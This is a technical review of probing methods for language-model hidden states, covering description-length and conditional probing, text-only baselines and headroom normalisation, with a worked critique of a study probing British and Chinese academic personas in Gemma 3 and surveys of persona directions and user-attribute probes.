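Two probes can reach the same accuracy with different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort by treating probing as sending a message. Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives probability p to a true label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and a label with probability 0.9 takes about 0.15.

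Bob doesn't have the trained probe at first. In the online code, he and Alice train identical probes as the labels arrive:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

- K is the number of possible labels.
- t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, which Alice sends without any probe.
- pᵢ is the probability from a probe trained on blocks 1 to i.

Suppose 200 texts each have one of two labels, and the labels are sent in blocks of 25, 25, 50 and 100. Sending them all without a probe would take 200 bits. With a probe, the first block still takes 25 bits. If the probe then gives each true label a probability of 0.7 in the second block, 0.8 in the third and 0.9 in the last, the total is 25 + 12.9 + 16.1 + 15.2, or about 69 bits. For a probe that learns more slowly, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the total is 102 bits. Both probes do equally well on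 the last block, but the quicker one found a simpler pattern.

The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. KL(β ‖ α) measures how far training moved the distribution, in bits, and E averages the number of bits needed to encode the labels over weights drawn from β. The online code is easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe.

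Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a neural network with two hidden layers. These are the results with the online code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Description length, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took nearly twice as many bits to encode. The result was the same with the variational code. Voita and Titov also found that description length was stable across ten probe settings, whereas accuracy was not.

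Lauscher and colleagues used both the online code and ordinary probes to test for writers' age and gender, and the two methods generally agreed. Their first block was 0.1% of the data, which would be less than one text in a set of 200, so small studies need larger blocks. A short description length also doesn't show which pattern the probe used. If every Chinese text mentioned Beijing, for example, the labels would take very few bits to send.

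### Text-only baselines and conditional probing

The usual text-only baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count words and give more weight to those that occur in few texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts single words and word pairs, and reports how many points the best probe adds to the strongest baseline.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama 3.2 3B's hidden states to identify which of ten emotions a short description expressed. The probe reached 63.6%, far above the 10% expected by chance. A TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6%, so the hidden states added only 9 points over word frequencies alone.

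A probe can beat a text classifier overall but add nothing for some labels. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) probes for the operation a model performs at each reasoning step. The probes beat the text classifiers overall in all three models, but one operation, breaking a problem into parts, had such distinctive stock phrases that the text classifier did slightly better. In a nationality study, the words might similarly explain the probe's score for British texts but not for Chinese ones, so each nationality needs its own comparison.

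Researchers can also build test texts in which the obvious words mislead. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses 220 such queries and probes for three properties of the capabilities each query requires. The probes got all three right for 60% of the queries, compared with 36 to 39% for the text-only baselines. A similar test for nationality might have a Chinese persona write about British universities.

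Subtracting a baseline from a probe's score is misleading when the two rely on different information. Suppose there are two equally common nationalities, and spelling identifies the right one in 80% of texts. The hidden states no longer encode the spelling, but they reveal the nationality in the other 20%. If both classifiers guess when they have no information, the text classifier gets 80 + 10 = 90% and the probe gets 20 + 40 = 60%. Subtraction gives the probe a score of −30 points, even though the two classifiers together could reach 100%.

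Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe the baseline's information as well:

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance, B is the baseline's features, h is the hidden state, and [B; h] is B and h joined into one vector. The zeros keep the input the same length when h is absent. In the spelling example, the hidden states contribute a gain of 100 − 90 = 10 points.

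If performance is measured by log loss, the gain estimates a quantity called conditional V-information:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

Y is the label, V is the set of probes the researcher allows, and H_V is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach with the given inputs. Specifying V matters because information that only a complex decoder could extract shouldn't count when the probe is linear.

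Hewitt and colleagues used word embeddings as the baseline B and probed ELMo for parts of speech. Subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent decline came from losing information that the embeddings already had. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information absent from the embeddings also lasted into much deeper layers than subtracting the baseline suggested. Conditional probing did not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

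With 200 texts and thousands of word features, the joint probe will overfit easily. A researcher can instead append the text classifier's score to the hidden state as a single feature. For each training text, this score should come from a classifier that did not train on that text, or it will look more reliable than it is.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A gain of 9 points is large if only 10 were available and small if 45 were. Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is what some restricted information O, such as word counts, can predict about a target T. The ceiling is what the full input I can predict. For numerical targets these are

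floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. Both reference points are therefore values of R², the share of the variance that a predictor explains. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is

U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

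Suppose T is the sum of two coin tosses, each worth 1 or −1, so its variance is 2. O reveals the first toss, which leaves a variance of 1 and gives a floor of 0.5. The full input also reveals the second toss in half the cases, which leaves an average variance of 0.5 and gives a ceiling of 0.75. A probe with an R² of 0.6 has recovered (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.75 − 0.5), or 40% of the headroom. If O revealed nothing, the floor would be 0 and the same probe would have recovered 80%.

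The ceiling matters most when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task in which both reference points can be calculated exactly. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the headroom recovered was 0.78 before and 0.82 after, so the lower R² did not show that the model's representation had deteriorated. The gain from conditional probing roughly halved, so it would have been misleading too. Likewise, if a nationality probe does worse on recent abstracts, the reason may be that they contain fewer clues to nationality.

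Ceilings are hard to estimate for real language, and Garg sets them to 1 for published probes of language models. This can only lower a positive normalised score. The floor may instead make the score too high, because a better text classifier might raise the floor and shrink the probe's lead.

The floor also depends on what the researcher includes in O. For a nonlinear probe of the Othello board, the recovered share was 72% when the baseline was given only the move number and the square's position, and 45% when it was also given who had placed each disc. Garg recommends choosing O before looking at the probe's score, or reporting a series of increasingly informative baselines. When an estimated floor falls well below chance, Garg reports the scores without normalising them.

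### Place names and role-played users

Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of named places. Garg computed a baseline for these probes using sequences of two to four characters from each name. Spelling can reveal a lot about a place's location, since some of the names included a state or a New York borough.

| Places | Floor (R²) | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B | Headroom recovered, 7B / 70B |
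|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% / 4% |

For the 70-billion-parameter model on world places, the calculation is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.30 / 0.39, or 77%. The hidden states contain geographical information that the probe could not have learned from the spelling of the names. On New York City places, the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error and the smaller model's is below the floor, so neither score is evidence that the model has learned the city's geography.

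The probes for user attributes gave a different result. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write the role-played conversations. The prompt for a male user included the instruction "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender". They trained probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. Garg trained classifiers on counts of words and character sequences from the same conversations:

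| Attribute | Chance | Text only | Probe with inserted sentence | Probe on the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every probe with the inserted sentence scored within the text classifier's margin of error, and every probe on the user's own message scored below the text classifier. The normalised scores are unstable because the text classifier leaves so little room for improvement. For the probes with the inserted sentence, they range from 27% for gender to −24% for education, although the raw scores are within two points of the text classifier's. For the probes on the user's message, they fall as low as −117%. Garg therefore relies on the raw comparison.

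Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were not simply picking up information from the raw text, because accuracy generally rose with depth. But each probe used the hidden state of a single token, and attention needs several layers to gather clues from a long conversation into that token. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if all the clues were individual words.

A text classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored between 0.76 and 0.90 on Llama-2-Chat's, so part of the signal was the style of the model that wrote the conversations rather than information about the user. In Chen and colleagues' quality check, GPT-4's label matched the assigned age group for only 88% of conversations, 10 points below the word-count classifier's accuracy. Some of the disagreement was between neighbouring age groups, but the text classifier had probably also learned how the two generators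 portray each group.

Garg points out that these accuracies don't show whether Llama-2-Chat has a model of its user. Deciding that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. Chen and colleagues' steering experiments are separate evidence that the floor doesn't affect.

### Grouped splits and transfer tests

A text-only baseline doesn't protect against patterns that exist only in one dataset, since the text classifier and the probe can both learn them. If an author has texts in both the training and the test set, a probe can use the author's favourite subjects to predict the label. A grouped split prevents this by keeping all of an author's texts in the same set. With personas, the group is the template, so the British and Chinese versions of a prompt stay together. The folds used for choosing a layer need the same grouping, or the researcher may select the layer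 where authors are easiest to identify.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user. A probe on the network's internal vectors predicted the tweet author's gender with 60.1% accuracy and age group with 59.4%, where chance is 50%. The tweets came from 436 people, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the gender and age labels against the main task's labels, because otherwise a probe could predict gender by detecting mentions. When they trained the network to hide the attributes, a new probe could still recover them above chance.

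Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, repeated the experiment and tested the probes more widely. They first set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training set, then collected texts from other sources. These are the accuracies for the network that had not been trained to hide anything:

| Test texts | Age | Gender |
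|---|---|---|
| New authors, same Twitter collection | 67.9% | 56.8% |
| A new sample of 100 Twitter users | – | 50.9% |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | 51.6% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 50.9% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.4% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The probes scored above chance on the grouped split but almost at chance everywhere else. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of correlation that the probes could have used. Some hold in most contexts, such as the phrase "as a mother" for women. Others hold only in a particular sample. For example, "bling" might suggest one age range in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films. The rest arise by accident in a finite dataset. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on patterns specific to the original collection.

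The evidence is stronger for gender than for age because Barrett and colleagues tested gender on two new sets of tweets, but tested age only on other kinds of writing, where a real age signal might also look different. They did not re-examine Elazar and Goldberg's probes for race. They state that their results do not show whether the original data were biased or whether hiding the attributes works.

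A transfer test, which scores a probe on a different kind of text from the one it was trained on, can also support a probe when an ordinary test is uninformative. Garg re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained to tell true statements from false ones. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a text classifier reached 97 to 99%, so a high probe score on those statements meant little. When Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it fell to 49%. The probes scored 97% on the same transfer, so they had learned something other than the wording of the number statements.

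The text classifier has to be tested on the same transfer as the probe, because some cues carry over to the new text. Place names, for instance, would help a nationality probe in both research introductions and cover letters.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret because the probe may have learned a shortcut, the new texts may contain fewer clues, or the model may represent nationality along a different direction for those texts. Training a fresh probe on the new texts helps separate these possibilities. If the fresh probe beats a text-only baseline, the hidden states still contain information about nationality, but the original probe's direction does not capture it.

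### A checklist for a nationality probe

1. Decide whose nationality the probe should predict, and choose the text-only baselines before looking at its score. A useful series is text length, place names, all words, and character sequences.
2. Balance nationality against topic, length and date. Where that isn't possible, report the accuracy of the most common label within each group.
3. Split the data by author or template, including the folds used to choose the layer.
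4. For texts by real people, give each author a random label and test the probe on new texts by the same authors, to measure how well it can recognise them.
5. Shuffle the nationality labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.
6. Train the text-only classifiers on the same split as the probe, and report both scores for each nationality with confidence intervals.
7. Add the hidden states to the best text-only classifier and report the gain, along with an estimate of the ceiling if there is one.
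8. Test the probe and the text-only classifier on a new set of templates, a new genre and a different cue for nationality.

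## A worked case: British and Chinese academic personas in Gemma 3

Jackson and colleagues ran several of these checks on their nationality probe and published enough figures for readers to work through some of the others. They wanted to know whether Gemma 3 4B encodes nationality when writing as a British or Chinese academic, at which layers, and whether the difference shows in the prose.

### The texts and the scores

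The researchers wrote 45 prompt templates, each requesting the introduction to a research article, and combined each template with each of six persona clauses. The personas are a postdoc in English-medium instruction, a postdoc in Chinese-medium instruction, and a student, each in a British and a Chinese version. This gave 270 texts, 135 for each nationality.

The templates belong to three families. The "base" and "alt" templates specified about 200 words on English for academic purposes, language teaching and academic practice in engineering degrees. The "theory" templates specified about 300 words on subjects that combine engineering with ethics, social theory or political economy. The longest text had only 261 words, probably because generation stopped at 300 tokens, so some of the theory introductions may break off early. Generation always used the most probable next token, so the same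 prompt produces the same text every time, and there is one text for each combination of template and persona.

The main probe was a logistic regression on the average hidden state of the generated tokens. Jackson and colleagues chose the layer by cross-validation on 216 texts and tested once on the other 54. They trained similar probes for the medium of instruction and for the persona's role:

| Measure | Nationality | Medium | Role |
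|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Cross-validated accuracy | 0.968 | 0.884 | 0.940 |
| Held-out accuracy | 1.000 | 0.870 | 0.963 |
| Accuracy with shuffled labels | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.575 |
| Reported selectivity | 0.469 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| Text-only baseline, cross-validated | 0.371 | 0.417 | 0.676 |

The nationality probe got all 54 held-out texts right. Its selectivity of 0.469 adds nothing to this, because it is just 0.968 minus 0.499.

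Role needs a different baseline, 66.7%, because two-thirds of the texts have a postdoc persona and always answering "postdoc" would be right that often. The text classifier barely beats this baseline, and the role probe beats it by 27 points, which is less than the probe's reported selectivity suggests.

Jackson and colleagues also trained the nationality probe on one family of templates and tested it on another. Of the six pairings, five had accuracies between 0.84 and 0.933, while training on base and testing on theory gave 0.589. These figures are consistent with a test set of 90 texts per family. If so, 0.589 is 53 correct answers, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.69, which is compatible with guessing.

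They suggest that theory prompts activate somewhat different content in the model. A simpler explanation is that the new topics may shift every score by the same amount, and the published accuracies cannot rule this out. Suppose British texts score −2 and Chinese texts +2 in the base family, and theory topics add 3 to both. The scores become +1 and +5, so the probe labels every text Chinese and gets 50% accuracy, although it still ranks every Chinese text above every British one. Reporting the AUC would reveal this.

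### Differences at the highest-scoring tokens

A second probe scored individual tokens at layers 2, 10, 18, 24, 30 and 33. Jackson and colleagues kept five-token windows whose average absolute score passed a threshold that admitted the top 5% at layer 24. They also kept single tokens above a separate threshold, set at the top 2.5%. After removing doubtful cases, they had 6,961 windows and 2,353 single tokens. The grammatical labels came from Stanza, a language-analysis program.

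For comparison, they analysed all the sentences in the 270 texts, of which 1,734 passed the same quality filters. The table shows how often each feature occurred:

| Feature | Windows, British | Windows, Chinese | Sentences, British | Sentences, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier before the head word | 54.8% | 61.6% | – | – |
| Modifier after the head word | 8.3% | 6.2% | – | – |
| Hedge, such as "perhaps" | 3.4% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 8.3% |
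| Booster, such as "clearly" | 3.1% | 2.1% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Passive | 5.2% | 3.9% | 15.4% | 14.1% |

All five differences between the windows were statistically significant, but none of those between the sentences were. At the level of single tokens, modifiers, hedges, boosters and passives did not differ. Chinese tokens occurred more often in nominal predicates, as in "this is a challenge" (24.1% against 18.9%), and British tokens occurred more often in adverbial positions (18.7% against 14.2%).

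Vocabulary differed too. Words typical of British windows concerned evaluation and process, such as "reported", "recognised", "considerable", "supervisory" and "uncertainty". Those typical of Chinese windows concerned society and internationalisation, such as "globalization", "international", "specialized" and "consensus".

### How Jackson and colleagues interpret the results

They conclude that Gemma encodes culturally distinct ways of writing in its hidden states, but that these do not show in the output as a whole. They call this pattern consistent with "culturally hollow writing", meaning prose with "interactional fluency without cultural grounding". On this reading, the model has learned from its training data to associate British academics with evaluation and Chinese academics with internationalisation. They worry that students and teachers who use such prose as an example of academic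 English cannot detect these associations by reading it.

The paper finds only a partial match with how people write. The British windows had more hedges, which fits earlier research. But they also had more boosters, whereas a 2011 study by Hu and Cao, which the paper cites, found more boosters in abstracts from Chinese-medium journals.

The published figures give little support to the paper's suggestion that differences in vocabulary appear earlier in the network than structural ones. The contrasts in vocabulary and parts of speech both peak at layer 10, while the contrast in modifiers is largest at layers 2 and 30.

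Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several limits besides the lack of an intervention on the hidden states. All the texts came from the model they were probing, with no matched set of introductions by British and Chinese engineers. They used one kind of probe with one penalty setting. Stanza made nine recurrent kinds of error, and some noise remains after their corrections. Their proposed next steps are interventions, a human comparison corpus, strictly technical prompts and larger models.

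### Whether the probe detects the instruction

The problems below are inferences from the paper's design and published figures, with support from other work where named. They do not come from Jackson and colleagues.

Attention can copy information from the persona clause into each generated token if the clause is in range. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), five of every six layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. A short prompt and 300 generated tokens fit within that span, so the clause should be in range at every layer. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* lists layer 18 among Gemma's few layers with unlimited range, but with texts this short, layer 18 has no better access to the clause than the other layers.

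*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts the input as layer 0. Jackson and colleagues probably did the same, since they report 35 layers and Gemma 3 4B has 34 transformer layers.

The two personas' hidden states would differ even if their prose were identical. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, in a standard decoder, two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in models including Gemma 3 4B and found no pair with the same hidden state. Each generated token is the last token of the text so far, so the result applies to all of them.

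The theorem does not guarantee that a linear probe can find the difference, but probes usually seem able to. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 14 models the same 100 queries under five types of system prompt, including persona, formatting and safety instructions. A logistic regression identified the type of prompt with 97.8% accuracy on average and at least 85% at every layer, where chance was 21%. It worked even for safety prompts, which measurably changed the geometry of the hidden states at only 7% of layers, compared with 50% for persona prompts. It is therefore normal for a probe to detect an instruction almost perfectly, even when the instruction changes little else. Usama and Chang measured hidden states while the models processed the query, so their result is only indirect evidence about generated tokens.

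Jackson and colleagues' own data contain a hint that their probe detects the clause. Each persona has 45 texts, but the numbers of high-scoring windows are very uneven:

| | English-medium postdoc | Chinese-medium postdoc | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 1,525 | 168 | 1,675 |
| Chinese | 338 | 1,078 | 2,177 |

The British postdoc in Chinese-medium instruction and the Chinese postdoc in English-medium instruction have by far the fewest tokens above the threshold. The paper does not print the clauses, but these two presumably mix words associated with both nationalities, which could explain the low counts. If "British" adds 2 to a token's score and "English-medium" adds 1, while their Chinese counterparts subtract the same amounts, a British postdoc scores 3 in English-medium instruction but only 1 in Chinese-medium instruction, where few tokens would pass the threshold. The counts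 are also consistent with the model representing a British academic who works in Chinese as culturally mixed.

The probes for nationality, medium and role all peaked at layer 18. They may have been detecting three parts of one clause, but a broad plateau across layers could also make the peaks coincide. The probes' success on new template families does not settle whether they were detecting the clause, because every family contains the same six clauses.

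### Why the text baseline fell below chance

A text classifier that detected no signs of nationality should score about 50%. This one scored 37.1% in cross-validation, nearly four standard errors below 50% if its 216 predictions were independent. The balanced design probably caused the low score.

Each template has three British texts and three Chinese ones on the same topic. If one British text is held out and the other five are used for training, the classifier sees two British and three Chinese texts on that topic. Words specific to the topic are then more common in the Chinese training texts, so a classifier that relies only on them will label the held-out text Chinese. The reverse happens when a Chinese text is held out, so this classifier will be wrong every time.

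With random splits, some of the other five texts are held out as well. Suppose each is in the training set with probability t, and the classifier picks whichever nationality has more training texts on the topic, guessing if there is a tie. Then

accuracy = P(S > D) + ½ P(S = D)

where S is the number of training texts with the same nationality as the held-out text, out of two, and D is the number with the other nationality, out of three. In cross-validation, each probe trains on four-fifths of the 216 texts, or 64% of all 270. With t = 0.64 the accuracy is 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29. For the final test, t = 0.8 and the accuracy is 0.07 + 0.14 = 0.21.

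The reported 0.371 lies between 0.29 and 0.5. A classifier with no clues to nationality could score this if topic affected only some of its predictions. A classifier that found reliable clues in a tenth of the texts and relied on topic in the rest could score about the same, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.29 = 0.36. On the held-out texts, the baseline scored 0.463, or 25 out of 54. This is consistent with guessing but well above 0.21, so topic cannot explain all of its behaviour.

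The baseline therefore cannot show that the prose lacks clues to nationality, and the probe's 60-point lead over the baseline does not measure how much the hidden states add.

The same imbalance should also have lowered the hidden-state probe's score, because average hidden states reflect the topic too, but the probe still scored 0.968. Correcting the split would probably raise the text baseline's score and barely change the probe's.

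The baseline may have missed differences in spelling. The British word list includes "recognised", while the Chinese list includes "specialized" and "globalization". If Gemma uses British spelling for British personas and American spelling for Chinese ones, a careful reader could tell many of the texts apart. A classifier that counts whole words would struggle to use this difference because it treats "recognised" and "specialised" as unrelated. One that counts character sequences could learn that "ised" suggests a British persona and "ized" a Chinese one. A few example words do not establish a pattern, but anyone with the texts could check for one in minutes.

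### Circular token selection

Jackson and colleagues used a nationality probe to select tokens and then compared the selected tokens by nationality. This method can create differences that are not in the texts.

Suppose hedges are equally common in British and Chinese texts. Suppose also that the persona instruction gives every token a starting score of +2 in British texts and −2 in Chinese texts, and that hedges get an extra +1 in both. Hedges then score +3 in British texts and −1 in Chinese texts. A researcher who keeps only tokens with an absolute score of at least 2 will keep every British hedge and discard every Chinese one, so the selected tokens will show a large difference in hedging that doesn't exist in the full texts.

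This matches the pattern in the paper, which found differences at selected positions but none across whole sentences. The example assumes that hedges move hidden states in the "British" direction. If that held up on new texts, it would be a real association inside the model, but it would not mean that the model hedges more when it writes as a British academic.

The significance tests also treat the 6,961 windows as independent, although they come from only 270 texts, about 26 windows per text. If windows from the same text had a correlation of just 0.05, the effective sample size would be about 3,100. The p-values for hedges, boosters and passives, before correction for multiple tests, would then rise from between 0.007 and 0.011 to between 0.07 and 0.09. The overall difference in modifiers is larger and would remain significant, though the circularity could still affect it.

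The absence of differences in full sentences is weaker evidence than it looks. To compare structure, Jackson and colleagues labelled only the root of each sentence, usually its main verb. Sentences averaged about 30 words, so this leaves out most of the noun phrases where modifiers occur. If the true difference in hedging between sentences were as large as the one between windows (an odds ratio of 1.46), a test on 1,734 sentences would detect it only about a third of the time after correction for four comparisons. None of the reported sentence tests covers spelling or vocabulary.

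Among postdocs, the data do not show that nationality matters more than the medium of instruction. Jackson and colleagues concluded that medium could not explain the differences between nationalities because its effects were not significant, but the effect of nationality among English-medium postdocs was not significant either. That effect had a Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, of 0.069, compared with 0.075 for medium among British postdocs and 0.064 among Chinese ones. Nationality did have a significant effect among Chinese-medium postdocs, but that comparison depends on the 168 British windows, and Jackson and colleagues advise caution about it.

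### Four reruns that would settle most of this

The following four tests can all reuse the 270 texts. They would need little compute, since Jackson and colleagues ran the original study on a single modest GPU.

The simplest split groups the data by template, for example with 36 templates for training and 9 for testing. Every test topic is then absent from the training set, which has equal numbers of British and Chinese texts on each topic. Word counts and character sequences would give a usable text-only baseline on this split. If character sequences reached 90% accuracy, the claim that nationality is invisible in the prose would be wrong.

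The next step is to feed each finished introduction back to the model without the persona clause, keep the rest of the prompt, and train a new probe. Removing the clause is essential because, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?*, a model that processes the same transcript again produces essentially the same activations. If accuracy falls from 0.97 to the level of the text-only baseline, the original probe depended on the instruction. If it stays near 0.97, the prose contains clues to nationality that the model makes easy to decode.

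A researcher can also pair each text with the other nationality's prompt. The model processes an introduction it wrote as a British student, but with the Chinese student clause in the prompt, and the original probe scores the result. For each text, let P be +1 if the prompt is Chinese and −1 if it is British, and let T be the same for the persona under which the model wrote the text. The average scores then give

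score = c + αP + βT

where α is the effect of the prompt, β is the effect of the prose and c is a constant. Suppose these are the averages:

| | Chinese-persona text | British-persona text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese prompt | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| British prompt | −2.6 | −3.0 |

Changing the prompt moves the score by 5.6 and changing the text moves it by 0.4, so α is 2.8 and β is 0.2. A probe with these scores would detect almost only the prompt. If the two effects were not additive, the model would need an interaction term.

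The last test checks whether nationality stands out from other ways of grouping the personas. Six personas divide into two groups of three in ten ways, and only one of these separates the British personas from the Chinese ones. Another, for example, groups the British student with both English-medium postdocs. The researcher trains a probe for each of the ten divisions, using the grouped split. This is a control task in which the persona clause is the repeated unit.

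Each of the nine other divisions has two British personas and one Chinese persona on one side, and the reverse on the other. A probe that detected only nationality would therefore get four of the six personas right, or 67%. If the nine divisions score about 67% and nationality scores 97%, nationality is the main difference between the hidden states. If all ten score above 90%, the probe can tell the individual clauses apart, and a high score for nationality is unremarkable. The good results for medium and role suggest that at least some of the nine would score well above 67%.

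The same nine divisions can be used to check for circular selection. For each division, the researcher would train a token probe, select the highest-scoring windows and compare hedges and modifiers between the two groups. If these arbitrary groups differ as much as the British and Chinese windows did, the selection method is enough to explain the published differences.

It would also be useful to train the probe on the four postdoc personas and test it on the two student personas, because six clauses are a small sample of the ways to describe a British or Chinese academic, no matter how many texts the model writes from them.

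### Personas as internal states

The instruction might put the model into a persona state, a lasting pattern in its hidden states that affects how it writes. This possibility falls between a trace of the word "Chinese" and a set of clues in the prose. Several papers from 2026 look for persona states by assigning each persona a position along a few directions in activation space.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the hidden states over the response tokens, much as Jackson and colleagues did, but used five different prompts for each role and excluded responses that a judge model rated as out of character. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction runs from the model's default assistant character to fantastical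 characters, and steering along it changed how readily the models took on other identities. The method could be applied to nationality, and varying the prompts and filtering the responses would help with the problem of recognising individual clauses.

In a small preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists during a conversation, using one conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious entity. They shifted the information that attention retrieves from the model's earlier replies towards the assistant character, without changing the words. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, while the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. Information stored at earlier tokens can therefore affect the current persona separately from the text. Beckmann and Butlin also distinguish deep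 personas from shallow roles, which change how a model talks but leave most of its other representations intact. A Chinese postdoc persona assigned in one clause may be a shallow role.

Persona coordinates can also make probes more reliable. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built directions from honest and deceptive personas, and from sycophantic and blunt ones, then trained probes on just three coordinates per text. These probes usually transferred better to new datasets than probes on the full hidden states, though some did worse on their training dataset. The paper leaves open whether the clusters it found are real persona states or products of how the directions were built.

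The coordinates also depend on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted Qwen3-32B's assistant direction in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.969. Chinese scored 0.621, the lowest of the languages with plentiful web text. A nationality direction found in English introductions might therefore fail when the same personas write in Chinese.

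## What probes find about users and authors

A persona prompt names the nationality outright, and a probe can rely on that. Chatbot users rarely state their nationality. They may mention a name or a job, ask about a particular food, write in a dialect, or reveal almost nothing about themselves. Probe scores drop roughly in that order, from nearly perfect on explicit statements to modestly above chance on real conversations. Most of the evidence concerns gender, race, age and dialect. In the closest test of nationality on real users, the probe predicts only whether they come from Europe or the Americas.

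### Stated attributes, names and jobs

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti generated 2,500 prompts in which a user states their gender (male or female), race (Black or white) and class (rich or poor). The prompts also describe other people with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A classifier that counts single words could not identify the user's class from that example, because both "poor" and "rich" appear, but a classifier that counts pairs of words could, because "I'm poor" appears and "I'm rich" does not.

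They translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages, then trained a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at every layer of four models:

| Model | Best layer | AUC across the three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral 24B | 20 of 40 | 0.995 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33 of 40 | 0.999 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13 of 24 | 0.990 |
| OLMo2 1B | 13 of 16 | 0.921 |

In the three larger models, the probes' AUC was above 0.98 for every attribute. It stayed high when users only implied the attribute ("as a father"), and the probes' F1 scores barely fell over five more turns of conversation.

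Since the users state the attributes, these scores mostly show that the models track who said what about whom. In more informative transfer tests, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts in which the user gives only a name. For Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames. A word-count classifier trained on statements such as "I'm a woman" could not infer gender from "My name's Connor", so the probes must be using associations that the model learned in its own training.

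AUC measures only ranking, so these scores are possible even if a model rates every surname as probably white, as long as it places surnames common among Black Americans closer to "Black" than the rest. This may be why the models Tonneau and colleagues prompted seldom answered "Black" based on a name, although they tested different models.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared probe scores for occupations with US labour statistics using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly. The gender probe's ordering of 50 jobs correlated with the share of women in each job at 0.866 for Qwen, 0.823 for GPT-OSS and 0.785 for Magistral. The class probe's ordering correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.701 for GPT-OSS, 0.430 for Magistral and 0.396 for Qwen.

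They also used 59 items, such as sports and foods, that 398 Americans had rated for their associations with gender, race and class. GPT-OSS put 80.3% of pairs in the same order as the raters for gender and race, and 68.3% for class. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement varied by type of item, and on race it was 100% for names and 60% for foods, while on class it was 51% for clothes.

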